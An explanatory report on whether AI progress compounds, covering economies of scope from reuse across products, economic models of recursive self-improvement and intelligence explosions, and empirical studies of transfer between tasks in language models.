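# Whether AI progress compounds, and what reuse across products contributes

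## What it means for AI progress to compound

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) compounds if each advance helps produce the next. The term comes from finance, where interest earns further interest. It is often applied to companies with several AI products. A firm that develops a self-driving car learns things about cameras, chips and training that it can reuse in a robot. The firm then learns more from building the robot, and on this account its lead grows with every product it adds. People disagree about whether gains build on each other in this way or whether reuse mainly makes the next product cheaper to develop.

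Chip firms and carmakers that build robots emphasize reuse across products. In *Master Plan Part IV*, Tesla writes that it is "unifying our hardware and software at scale", and in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), describes the self-driving car and the humanoid robot as "Same stack. Different outcomes." AI laboratories and investors put more weight on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that it may soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. *The State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich (2026), lists "AI is building AI" first among the year's themes. Others are doubtful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that popular forecasts far overstate the length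 of the real research tasks that AI can handle. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in their doubts. Their rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that today's feedback loops are too weak to produce acceleration, but are getting stronger.

### How a model becomes a product

Most current AI systems use a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough examples, the weights store learned capabilities, which are skills that nobody programmed, such as reading a street scene or writing code.

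The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build AI models and systems in stages. They first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not yet adapted to a particular use. Post-training adapts it. Developers may train it further on a narrow dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images (fine-tuning), or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). They then build the model into a system that people can use. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. After release, developers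 gather feedback and fine-tune again, usually without repeating the pre-training.

The case for reuse is that pre-training, the stage that uses the most compute and data, is also the least specific to any one use. A company that has paid for it once can adapt the resulting model many times. A large model trained on broad data for this purpose is called a foundation model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the report's estimate, so a company that can avoid part of that cost on its second product has a real advantage over a newcomer building its first.

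AI progress depends on compute, data and expertise. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run models, and more of it allows larger models, longer training and more experiments. Data is what the model learns from. Expertise is knowing how to use the other two, such as which examples to keep, what to reward and how to arrange the network. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of the research compute at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went to final training runs in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments to find out what works, and their findings can be used in more than one product.

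Expertise can raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a better method halves the compute needed, algorithmic efficiency doubles. Cotra therefore treats capability as the product of the compute spent on training and the multiplier that better methods apply to it. A laboratory can improve its models by buying more chips or by finding better methods, and a chart of the models' scores looks much the same in either case.

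### What a saving does, and what it leaves alone

Suppose a driving system takes a company 100 units of work to build, and a warehouse robot would take another 100 from scratch. Because the base model, the simulator and the engineers' know-how carry over, the robot takes only 60. The two products together take 160 units of work instead of 200.

The company saves the 40 units only once. A's next version takes as long as it would have without B. The company can spend the 40 units on A to finish that version sooner, but the version after it gets no such help. Even if every later product also takes 60 units, the average per product falls towards 60 and no lower. A fixed staff that used to finish one product a year now finishes about 1.67 a year and stays at that rate. This is a large gain, and a company might well beat its rivals because of it.

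Distillation is a common way to make cheap models. Developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples. The student gains abilities at a fraction of the original cost. But the method needs a stronger model to copy from, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, it cannot directly improve the most advanced models.

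Now suppose that B also helps improve A. Each new version of A is 20 percent better than the last, but the easy improvements come first, so the second version takes 120 units of work and the third takes 144. Without help, a staff that supplies 100 units a year will take longer to produce each version. If robots in warehouses send back data or tools that save 20 units on the second version and 44 on the third, each version takes a year, and A improves by a steady 20 percent annually. If they save more than that, versions arrive less than a year apart and growth speeds up. If B saves only 20 units each time, the third version takes 124 units, and A's progress slows even though B keeps helping. So a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes an input to its next round, is not enough for progress to compound. Cunningham and colleagues remark that arguably most technologies have feedback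 loops.

### Four patterns of growth

People use "compounding" to mean at least three things, and a fourth pattern is often mistaken for it. The figures below are invented and show some measure of output, starting at 100. The one-time saving comes from the example above.

| Pattern | Outside inputs | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time saving | fixed | 100 | 167 | 167 | 167 | 167 |
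| Steady exponential growth | fixed | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | fixed | 100 | 120 | 150 | 195 | 263 |
| Input-driven growth | up 20% a year, fixed after year 2 | 100 | 120 | 144 | 144 | 144 |

A one-time saving raises the level but does not change the later growth rate. In steady exponential growth, the level rises by the same percentage every year. In self-sustaining acceleration, the percentage itself rises, here from 20 to 25, 30 and 35. Progress compounds in the strict sense when each gain helps produce later gains strongly enough that the growth rate does not fall while outside inputs stay fixed. Steady exponential growth and self-sustaining acceleration both meet this definition. Input-driven growth does not, because it continues only while someone keeps adding compute, money and staff. In the simplest case, shown in the table, growth stops when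 those additions stop.

Early figures are a poor guide to which pattern is at work. After one year, the one-time saving is ahead of everything else, and after two years, input-driven growth and steady exponential growth are identical. Telling them apart requires holding inputs constant, which no leading laboratory is going to do voluntarily. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. With inputs growing that fast, one would expect fast progress even if nothing compounded.

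One measure of capability that recurs in the debate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI calculates it by combining scores from 41 benchmarks (standardised tests), giving a model more credit for doing well on harder tests. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score shows how a model compares with others, and the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

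METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete at a stated success rate, often 50 percent. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. The time horizon therefore indicates how difficult a task the model can manage, mostly in software, not how long it can work unattended. A rise in either measure could result from compounding or from spending.

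### Economies of scope

Economists have a name for the saving in the example. Economies of scope exist when one firm can make several products together for less than it would cost to make them separately. In symbols, with *C* for cost,

*C*(A and B together) < *C*(A alone) + *C*(B alone),

or 160 < 100 + 100. The concept goes back to John Panzar and Robert Willig, whose 1981 article also explained where such savings come from. They proved, as Jovanovic (1993) summarises it, that economies of scope are equivalent to the presence of a shared input. Koh and Raval (2025), in *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs*, give ordinary examples: a machine that can make two products, a management team that oversees several lines, an advertisement that lifts a whole brand, knowledge of one product that lowers the cost of a related one.

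Measured savings of this kind tend to be modest. Koh and Raval used 1970s surveys of large American manufacturers, which separated the inputs used by a single line of business from those shared across the firm. They estimated that halving the shared inputs would cut output by 3.4 percent for the average multi-product firm and by 4.0 percent for firms with ten or more lines. In simulated mergers between firms with no overlapping lines, pooling the shared inputs raised revenue by 1.5 to 2.4 percent on average.

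Machinery and management in the 1970s may be a bad model for AI. Knowledge is non-rival, so many products can use it at once without using it up, and Ding (2023) found economies of scope concentrated in knowledge-intensive industries such as electronics, aerospace and medical equipment. But he estimated only a small effect across the economy, with a one percent rise in output lowering prices by about 0.04 percent through joint production. Jovanovic put the benefit of spillovers between a diversified firm's research programmes at 2.5 to 30 percent. A foundation model is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy, so the benefit from reusing it could plausibly be larger than any of these estimates. However, the inequality above compares only two costs and doesn't include time, so even a large gap between them doesn't imply anything about how soon the next version will come.

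### The argument in four premises

To get from reuse to compounding, the argument needs four things to be true.

1. Learned capabilities transfer. Transfer is the effect of training on one task, product or machine on performance in another. It can be positive or negative, and it may be strong for one skill and absent for its neighbour: a model that has learned to spot pedestrians could help a robot avoid people and still be useless for gripping a cup.
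2. Data, chips and expertise can be shared. Data and methods are non-rival. Chips are not, since an hour of computing spent on the robot is an hour the car does not get, and the same goes for an engineer's working day, though not for what the engineer knows.
3. Gains return to their source. Product B has to give back something that improves the next version of A or of the model beneath both, whether that is data, a training method, a software tool or money.
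4. Returns do not shrink faster than gains accumulate. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the help flowing back has to grow at least enough to make up for it.

Transfer and sharing can produce economies of scope by themselves, and much of the evidence companies offer concerns those two premises. A demonstration that a robot learns faster because it started from a car's software supports the figure of 60 in the example, but it doesn't show whether the car then improves. The loop's overall strength is the product of the strengths of its links, so every imperfect link weakens it, and a company with excellent transfer but no channel back from the robot has no loop at all.

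Whether money counts as an outside input depends on where it comes from. If a company buys chips for product A with profits from product B, it has a financial feedback loop, even if no code passes between the two products. Cunningham and colleagues model this as an economic feedback loop and consider it obvious that such effects already occur within single firms. Chips bought with investors' money are different, because that funding depends on investors expecting growth and stops if they change their minds.

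The laboratories' version of the argument depends less on reuse across products. A laboratory can sell a model that writes code, and its own researchers also use the model to build the next one. This feedback loop could be strong even if driving data never helped a robot pick anything up. It still depends on the fourth premise, because researchers who find better methods faster also run out of the easy ones sooner.

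## When reuse raises the growth rate and when it only saves work once

Whether better methods arrive faster than the easy ones run out depends on an elasticity, which here is the percentage by which a laboratory's yearly improvement rises when its technology is one percent better and other inputs stay fixed. If the elasticity is above one, the technology's percentage growth rate rises over time. If it is between zero and one, that rate falls, even though the laboratory still improves its technology by more each year than it did the year before.

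### Ideas that get harder to find

Many models of AI progress begin with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research effort turns into new technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains it term by term. With slightly simpler symbols than his, it is

improvement per year = *d* × *L*ᵖ × *A*¹⁻ᵇ

*A* is the level of the technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. *L* is the number of researchers, and *d* is how productive each of them is. The exponent *p* is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If *p* is 0.5, quadrupling the staff only doubles the progress. The exponent *b* is greater than zero and accounts for the easy ideas running out.

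Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = *d* × *L*ᵖ ÷ *A*ᵇ

With a fixed staff *L*, the growth rate falls as the technology *A* improves. If *b* is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about 29 percent. The growth rate stays constant only if *L*ᵖ rises as fast as *A*ᵇ, and then the technology grows *p*/*b* times as fast as the staff.

The productivity term *d* does not appear in that ratio, so a one-time productivity gain from reuse does not raise the long-run growth rate. Suppose that sharing a simulator and a base model makes every researcher 1.67 times as productive, the same gain as in the robot example earlier. Growth immediately rises by two thirds, but the company uses up the easy ideas sooner, and growth gradually returns to *p*/*b* times the growth of the staff. With *b* at 0.5, the technology ends up about 2.8 times as advanced as it would otherwise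 have been, but grows no faster than before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. In the simplest version of that model, more productive research speeds up progress without affecting whether gains amplify each other.

Research in the wider economy fits the equation well. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort rose substantially while productivity per researcher fell. The chip industry kept doubling the density of its chips, but by the time of the study a doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues take this research to imply an elasticity well below 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. So even decades of steady technical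 progress may be input-driven growth.

### Three regimes

The exponent 1 − *b* covers only a technology's direct effect on its own further progress. A technology can also affect its progress indirectly, most obviously when an AI system does some of the research. The total elasticity includes both direct and indirect effects. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the elasticities along each route and adding the results.

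Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.4, one percent more algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.8 percent more capable, and one percent more capability speeds up research by 0.5 percent. The indirect route then contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the total elasticity is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

If the total elasticity *e* stays constant and outside inputs are fixed, the growth rate is proportional to *A*ᵉ⁻¹. The table shows how many years each doubling takes for a technology that starts out growing at 20 percent a year.

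| Total elasticity | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 11.7 | Growth slows |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Self-sustaining acceleration |

Below 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. Economists call a value of exactly 1 a knife edge because the slightest change in either direction leads to a different regime. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the bottom row, the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, ending at a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real technology to reach infinity, but such a formula can still accurately describe part of the path before some limit takes over.

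Ord also considers the extreme case where AI does all the research. The number of researchers is then compute multiplied by *A*, because a model that runs twice as efficiently supplies twice as many workers on the same chips. Substituting this product for *L* raises the exponent on *A* from 1 − *b* to 1 + *p* − *b*. With compute fixed, growth accelerates only if *p* exceeds *b*, meaning that the benefit of the extra workers outweighs the growing difficulty of the ideas. Under Jones's equation, then, full automation doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea in 1965, wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

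### Two products and the way back

With several products, each has an elasticity with respect to its own level and to the level of every other product. Take a company with a car and a robot. If the car's technology is one percent better, further work on the car goes 0.6 percent faster and work on the robot goes 0.3 percent faster. The robot has the same effects in reverse. These four numbers form a matrix:

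| | Car 1% better | Robot 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the car's rate of improvement | +0.6% | +0.3% |
| Effect on the robot's rate of improvement | +0.3% | +0.6% |

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derived the condition for acceleration in this kind of network. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number calculated from it, replaces the total elasticity, and growth accelerates if that number is above 1.

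Repeated multiplication gives the eigenvalue. A one percent boost to both products raises the car's rate of improvement by 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 percent, and the robot's by the same amount. Feeding 0.9 back in as the new boost gives 0.81, then 0.73. Each round multiplies the boost by 0.9, so the eigenvalue is 0.9 and growth slows, even though improvements transfer in both directions. If the cross elasticities were 0.5 instead of 0.3, each round would multiply the boost by 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

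If the car helps the robot, with a cross elasticity of 0.5, but the robot doesn't help the car, the car's boost shrinks from 1 to 0.6, 0.36 and 0.22 in successive rounds. The robot's boost first grows from 1 to 1.1, because it benefits from the car, but then shrinks to 0.96, 0.76, 0.56 and 0.40. The robot's factor from one round to the next approaches 0.6, the same factor each product would have alone.

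When both products have the same own elasticity, the eigenvalue equals that elasticity plus the square root of the two cross elasticities multiplied together.

| Own elasticity | Car to robot | Robot to car | Dominant eigenvalue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Growth slows |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Growth accelerates |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | Growth slows |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.88 | Growth slows |
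| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Steady exponential growth |

The two cross elasticities are multiplied together under the square root, so if either is zero, that term is zero. One-way transfer therefore cannot make growth compound, however large it is, as long as each product's own elasticity is below 1. The robot programme still gains a great deal from it. In the one-way example, its growth rate eventually approaches 5.6 divided by the number of years elapsed, compared with 2.5 divided by the same number if the car had never existed. That is 56 percent rather than 25 percent in year ten, and 28 percent rather than 12.5 percent in year twenty. A larger one-way elasticity raises the 5.6, but the growth rate still halves whenever the elapsed time doubles.

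The last two rows are probably closer to real companies than the symmetrical ones. A mature car programme with millions of hours of driving could help a new robot, but it is less clear how a few thousand robots could help the car programme. With a cross elasticity of 0.8 from car to robot, progress compounds if the elasticity from robot to car is above 0.2, but not if it is 0.1.

The products in the matrix could also belong to different companies. Burtsev models laboratories that learn from each other through published findings, shared software and people changing jobs. He shows that the whole network can amplify improvements even if no single laboratory does, much as the car and robot in the second row get above 1 only together. AI progress could therefore compound across the industry without any one company's lead compounding.

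Cunningham and colleagues point out that the financial feedback loop could also, in principle, cause acceleration by itself because it doesn't require a better method, although for now outside investment pays for most of what the laboratories spend. Davidson and colleagues include both the technological and the economic loop. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

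### Deeper results and easier improvements

The latest product would usually have been much harder to build from nothing, as people who argue that reuse compounds often point out. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, explains why this doesn't settle whether reuse compounds. He separates two things that a system can gain from its earlier work.

In cumulative deepening, each achievement in a series would take more work than the last if the system started from scratch, but what it has kept from earlier stages reduces that work. In Sunehag's example, a program reads a growing string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones is odd or even. Starting from scratch, it takes *n* + 1 steps for a string of *n* digits. If it has kept its previous answer and its place in the string, it reads only the new digit and needs 2 steps. Over the first 100 strings, keeping this information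 reduces the total from 5,150 steps to 200.

The saving on each string grows without limit, but the next string always takes 2 steps. The next task takes less work only if the saving grows by more than the difficulty does, and here the two grow equally. A robotics company could similarly report ever larger savings against a from-scratch estimate while each new robot took as long as the one before.

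The other is recursive gain, in which a system contributes to building its own successor, and the successor then needs less work than the system would have needed for the next comparable improvement, or achieves a larger one with the same resources. Sunehag insists on measuring each improvement relative to the system that produced it. Otherwise a successor could look better at improving itself just because some fixed target had come within reach. If "comparable" means an equal percentage gain and computing resources stay fixed, recursive gain in every round corresponds to the bottom row of the doubling table, and rising work per improvement corresponds to the top row. Recursive gain also has a limit when work comes in whole steps. If an improvement takes 1,000 steps, the number of steps can fall at most 999 times, after which only larger improvements can count as further gains.

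Sunehag counts an improvement as recursive self-improvement only if the gain recurs from one generation to the next. Progress can get faster in calendar time without meeting that standard, because more people and machines work in parallel or because work shifts from a scarce resource to a plentiful one. Suppose an improvement takes 10,000 researcher-hours and 1 million chip-hours, and a laboratory can supply 100 researcher-hours and 50,000 chip-hours a day. The researchers need 100 days and the chips need 20, so the improvement takes 100 days if both can work at the same time. The next improvement is harder, but AI agents now do much of the coding, so it takes 4,000 researcher-hours and 2.5 million chip-hours. The researchers now need 40 days and the chips need 50, so the improvement takes 50 days.

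The laboratory has halved the time between improvements, which would look like acceleration from outside, although the second improvement took 2.5 times as much computing as the first. Chips are now the limit, so if the next improvement again needs 2.5 times as much computing as the one before, it will take 125 days unless someone buys more chips. For this reason, Sunehag recommends tracking human and machine work separately. His accounting also includes work done outside the laboratory, such as public code and training tasks that other firms prepare, because this work can shorten development even while total work grows.

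According to Burtsev, a system just above the threshold may amplify gains so slowly at first that its progress is mistaken for ordinary progress. The length of a development cycle also limits the speed of amplification. If each cycle takes six months and multiplies a small gain by 1.5, that gain cannot grow more than 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers the laboratory hires.

### Why an acceleration can end

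The elasticities considered so far are constant, so an acceleration, once started, would continue forever. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of model training than with others, and that this will cause growth spurts, or temporary accelerations.

Suppose a training process has two necessary parts, each using 50 units of compute, and AI helps researchers improve only the second. Halving the second part's compute lowers the total from 100 to 75, which raises overall efficiency by 33 percent. Halving it again raises efficiency by 20 percent, and a third halving by 11 percent. Because the first part still needs 50 units, even unlimited progress on the second could only double overall efficiency. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the second part's efficiency equals that part's share of total compute. This share falls from one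 half to one ninth after three halvings, which lowers the product of elasticities around the loop.

Reuse between products probably has the same problem. If reusing a car's software removes almost all the work of making a robot navigate, nearly all the remaining work is developing its hands, and further improvements to navigation hardly shorten the project.

A low limit on possible improvement has a similar effect. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50 percent of the chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast, whereas researchers have improved some other algorithms by orders of magnitude. AI can also lack something it needs, such as human judgement about which experiments matter, compute to run them, or good data. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and less with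 designing new architectures, where a real test takes many.

Burtsev describes the end of an acceleration using the ratio of the feedback's strength to how quickly research is getting harder. Gains amplify while this ratio is above 1. In one of his illustrations, capability runs from 0 to a limit of 1, and the difficulty term is 2 ÷ (1 − capability). If the feedback stays at an invented strength of 5, the ratio is 2.5 at the start and 1.25 at the halfway point. It falls below 1 when capability passes 0.6, and reaches 0.5 when capability is 0.8. The limit applies to one way of building AI, so a new architecture could raise it and start another period of amplification. Over a long enough time, a series of these periods might look like one smooth trend.

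An acceleration could also be confined to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones appear in their condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency. The condition for broad capabilities adds a term for how their benefit from better algorithms changes as algorithms improve. Suppose the total elasticity of algorithmic efficiency is 1.2, and each one percent rise in efficiency reduces the elasticity of broad capabilities by 0.3 percent. The sum is then 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1, so broad capabilities slow down even though the algorithms accelerate.

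This could happen if practical skills depend on data that better algorithms cannot replace. The division is deliberately simplified, and the narrow side might well include much of mathematics and programming, where progress would still have large economic effects. But the division matters for reuse, because a laboratory whose models rapidly get better at writing training code would have a strong feedback loop, but its robots might improve no faster than before.

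### What constant-elasticity models leave out

The standard equations omit the time each round of the loop takes. In them, progress is continuous, and every small gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help them. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If it never falls below three months, at most 40 rounds fit into the ten years of the doubling table, so total progress over that period is finite as long as each round's gain is finite.

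A singularity would require generation times to shrink quickly. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, add up to two years, so infinitely many rounds fit into that time. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum eventually exceeds any number of years. Ord proves that a singularity requires the first kind of shrinkage, together with gains that add up without limit, and that larger gains per round cannot make up for generation times whose sum is infinite. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Growth could still outpace every exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, though the standard equations exclude this possibility because of the particular formula they use. A loop through cars and robots is likely to have a longer generation time than one through software, since a company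 has to build machines and put them to work before it gets any data back.

The equations also imply that a large enough research staff could make any amount of progress in an afternoon, even though Jones's exponent *p* makes each additional researcher less useful. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. A robot factory's productivity will not double within ten minutes, however many engineers join it, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement before moving on to the next. He proposes that useful research effort is limited by the number of researchers or by the technology for dividing and combining their work, whichever is scarcer.

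If that technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell concedes that AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share their results instantly. He expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, but that increase would not remove the limit.

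An elasticity compares percentage changes, but a one percent rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index has no clear meaning because the index has an arbitrary zero. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by using an exponential of the score, and the strength of the complete loop doesn't depend on how they scale it. Ord has a more basic objection to models that use algorithmic efficiency as *A*. They describe a growing supply of AI labour at a given level of ability, so they leave out the possibility that the AI researchers themselves become more intelligent. He regards such models as something like a lower bound.

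Measurements could settle some of this. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much the tools change the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

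## Transfer between tasks in language models

The car-and-robot example used invented cross elasticities. Researchers have come closest to measuring such effects in language models, because they can train a model on one kind of task and compare its scores on another kind before and after that training.

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To continue a physics problem, a court ruling and a computer program, it needs grammar, facts and some ability to follow an argument. Many of the internal patterns it learns, which researchers call features, are useful in more than one kind of text. Fine-tuning starts from the weights that hold these features rather than from random weights, so the new examples mainly have to teach the model which features to use and supply whatever is missing. Sunehag describes pre-training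 as work done in advance that reduces the work of later tasks, like a table of solved chess endgames that a program looks up during play.

### How much data pre-training saves

In 2021 a team at OpenAI put a number on this saving. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models on Python code from scratch and others on English text first and Python afterwards. For each pre-trained model, they worked out how much more Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to predict Python equally well. They called this amount the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula, given here with Latin letters for the paper's Greek exponents:

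*T* = *k* × *F*ᵘ × *N*ᵛ

*T* is the effective data transferred and *F* is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, both in characters. *N* is the number of weights in the model, and *k* sets the overall scale. The exponent *u* describes how quickly *T* grows with the fine-tuning data, and the team took a small *u* to mean that the pre-training and fine-tuning data are similar. The exponent *v* describes how much more a larger model benefits from the same pre-training.

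For English to Python, *k* is 19,000, *u* is 0.18 and *v* is 0.38. For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, *F*ᵘ is about 9.7 and *N*ᵛ about 774, so *T* is about 142 million characters. Pre-training on English is worth about 475 times the fine-tuning data. The paper's graph shows a figure closer to 1,000 times, so the formula is only a rough fit here. With ten times as much Python, *T* rises to 215 million characters, only 72 times the fine-tuning data. Pre-training therefore helps a new product most when the product has little data of its own.

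Closely related data helped less than one might expect. When half the pre-training text was code in other programming languages, the formula gives about 545 million characters for the same example, less than four times the figure for pre-training on English alone. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that training on Python itself was much better than training on other programming languages.

When Python was plentiful, pre-training on English even harmed small models. They never caught up with models trained from scratch, even on 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size could use well. The team called this ossification because pre-training seemed to make the weights harder to change, but thought that large models might behave differently. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) has since reported a related problem in larger models, which can become harder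 to adapt after very long pre-training, especially to tasks unlike the pre-training data.

Later work has looked at more than one target. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took a model with 2.8 billion weights, saved at 15 points during its pre-training, and fine-tuned each version on five datasets. He fitted the equation

loss = (*B* ÷ *p*ᵃ + *G*) ÷ *f*ᶜ + *E*

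where loss is the model's prediction error, *p* the amount of pre-training, *f* the amount of fine-tuning data and *E* the error that no model could remove. As *p* grows, *B* ÷ *p*ᵃ shrinks towards zero but *G*, the transfer gap, stays. Only data from the task itself can reduce what remains. The gap ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for an encyclopedia of a fictional universe. It is an imperfect measure of distance, though. A cat's genome had a gap of only 0.55, which Barnett attributes to how little there is to learn from the sequence.

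In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments on human languages and estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders the others. They compared a model trained on one language with a model trained half on that language and half on another. If the bilingual model needs exactly twice as much text to reach the same error, the other language has contributed nothing and the score is zero. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so a typical partner language hindered learning. But close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, and English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages. Adding languages also did less harm to larger models, which have more capacity to share.

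### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a program can check answers and reward the correct ones. If the resulting skill carries over to other kinds of work, the model improves at that work without the developer paying for separate training.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other fields. In a controlled comparison, they then trained copies of one model on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems, using Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy learned by imitating full solutions from a stronger model (supervised fine-tuning). Another learned by reinforcement learning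 and received only the correct final answers.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

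Reinforcement learning and imitation both taught the model mathematics, but imitation damaged several other skills. It seems to have changed the model far more than necessary. When asked to write a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement learning departed from the original model's most likely wording at 14 tokens. The model trained by imitation departed from it at 158 tokens, many of them words carried over from mathematical reasoning, such as "wait" and "alternatively".

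The good results for reinforcement learning have only partly held up. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) used the same collection of mathematics problems on the same Qwen model and on Google's Gemma-3-12B. Each cell below gives the scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
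| Programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Outside mathematics, the two models' scores mostly moved in opposite directions. The comparison is imperfect because Gemma had already been through post-training and Qwen had not. But the Qwen results also conflict with the earlier ones. Its instruction-following score rose slightly in one study and fell by almost seven points in the other, although both used the same base model and the same source of problems. Apparently, details of training or testing can turn a small gain into a loss.

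Cheng and colleagues explain this by treating a model as having a library of strategies, such as working a problem out algebraically or trying every case. In their simplified account, reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that training supports most strongly, in their original proportions, and drops the others. Suppose a model facing a new task uses strategies A, B and C 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, and training on mathematics favours A and B. After training, it uses A 62.5 percent of the time (50 ÷ 80) and never uses C, so it chooses correctly more often if the task needs A and never if the task needs C. The same training can therefore cause both transfer and forgetting, depending on what the new task requires and which strategies the model tended to use before. In 240 sampled questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question did fall after training, from 3.24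 to 2.66.

Training on code also improved mathematics. When the team added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems used to train Qwen, the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, rose to 46.2, from 33.1 with mathematics alone. Its instruction-following score fell further, to 56.7.

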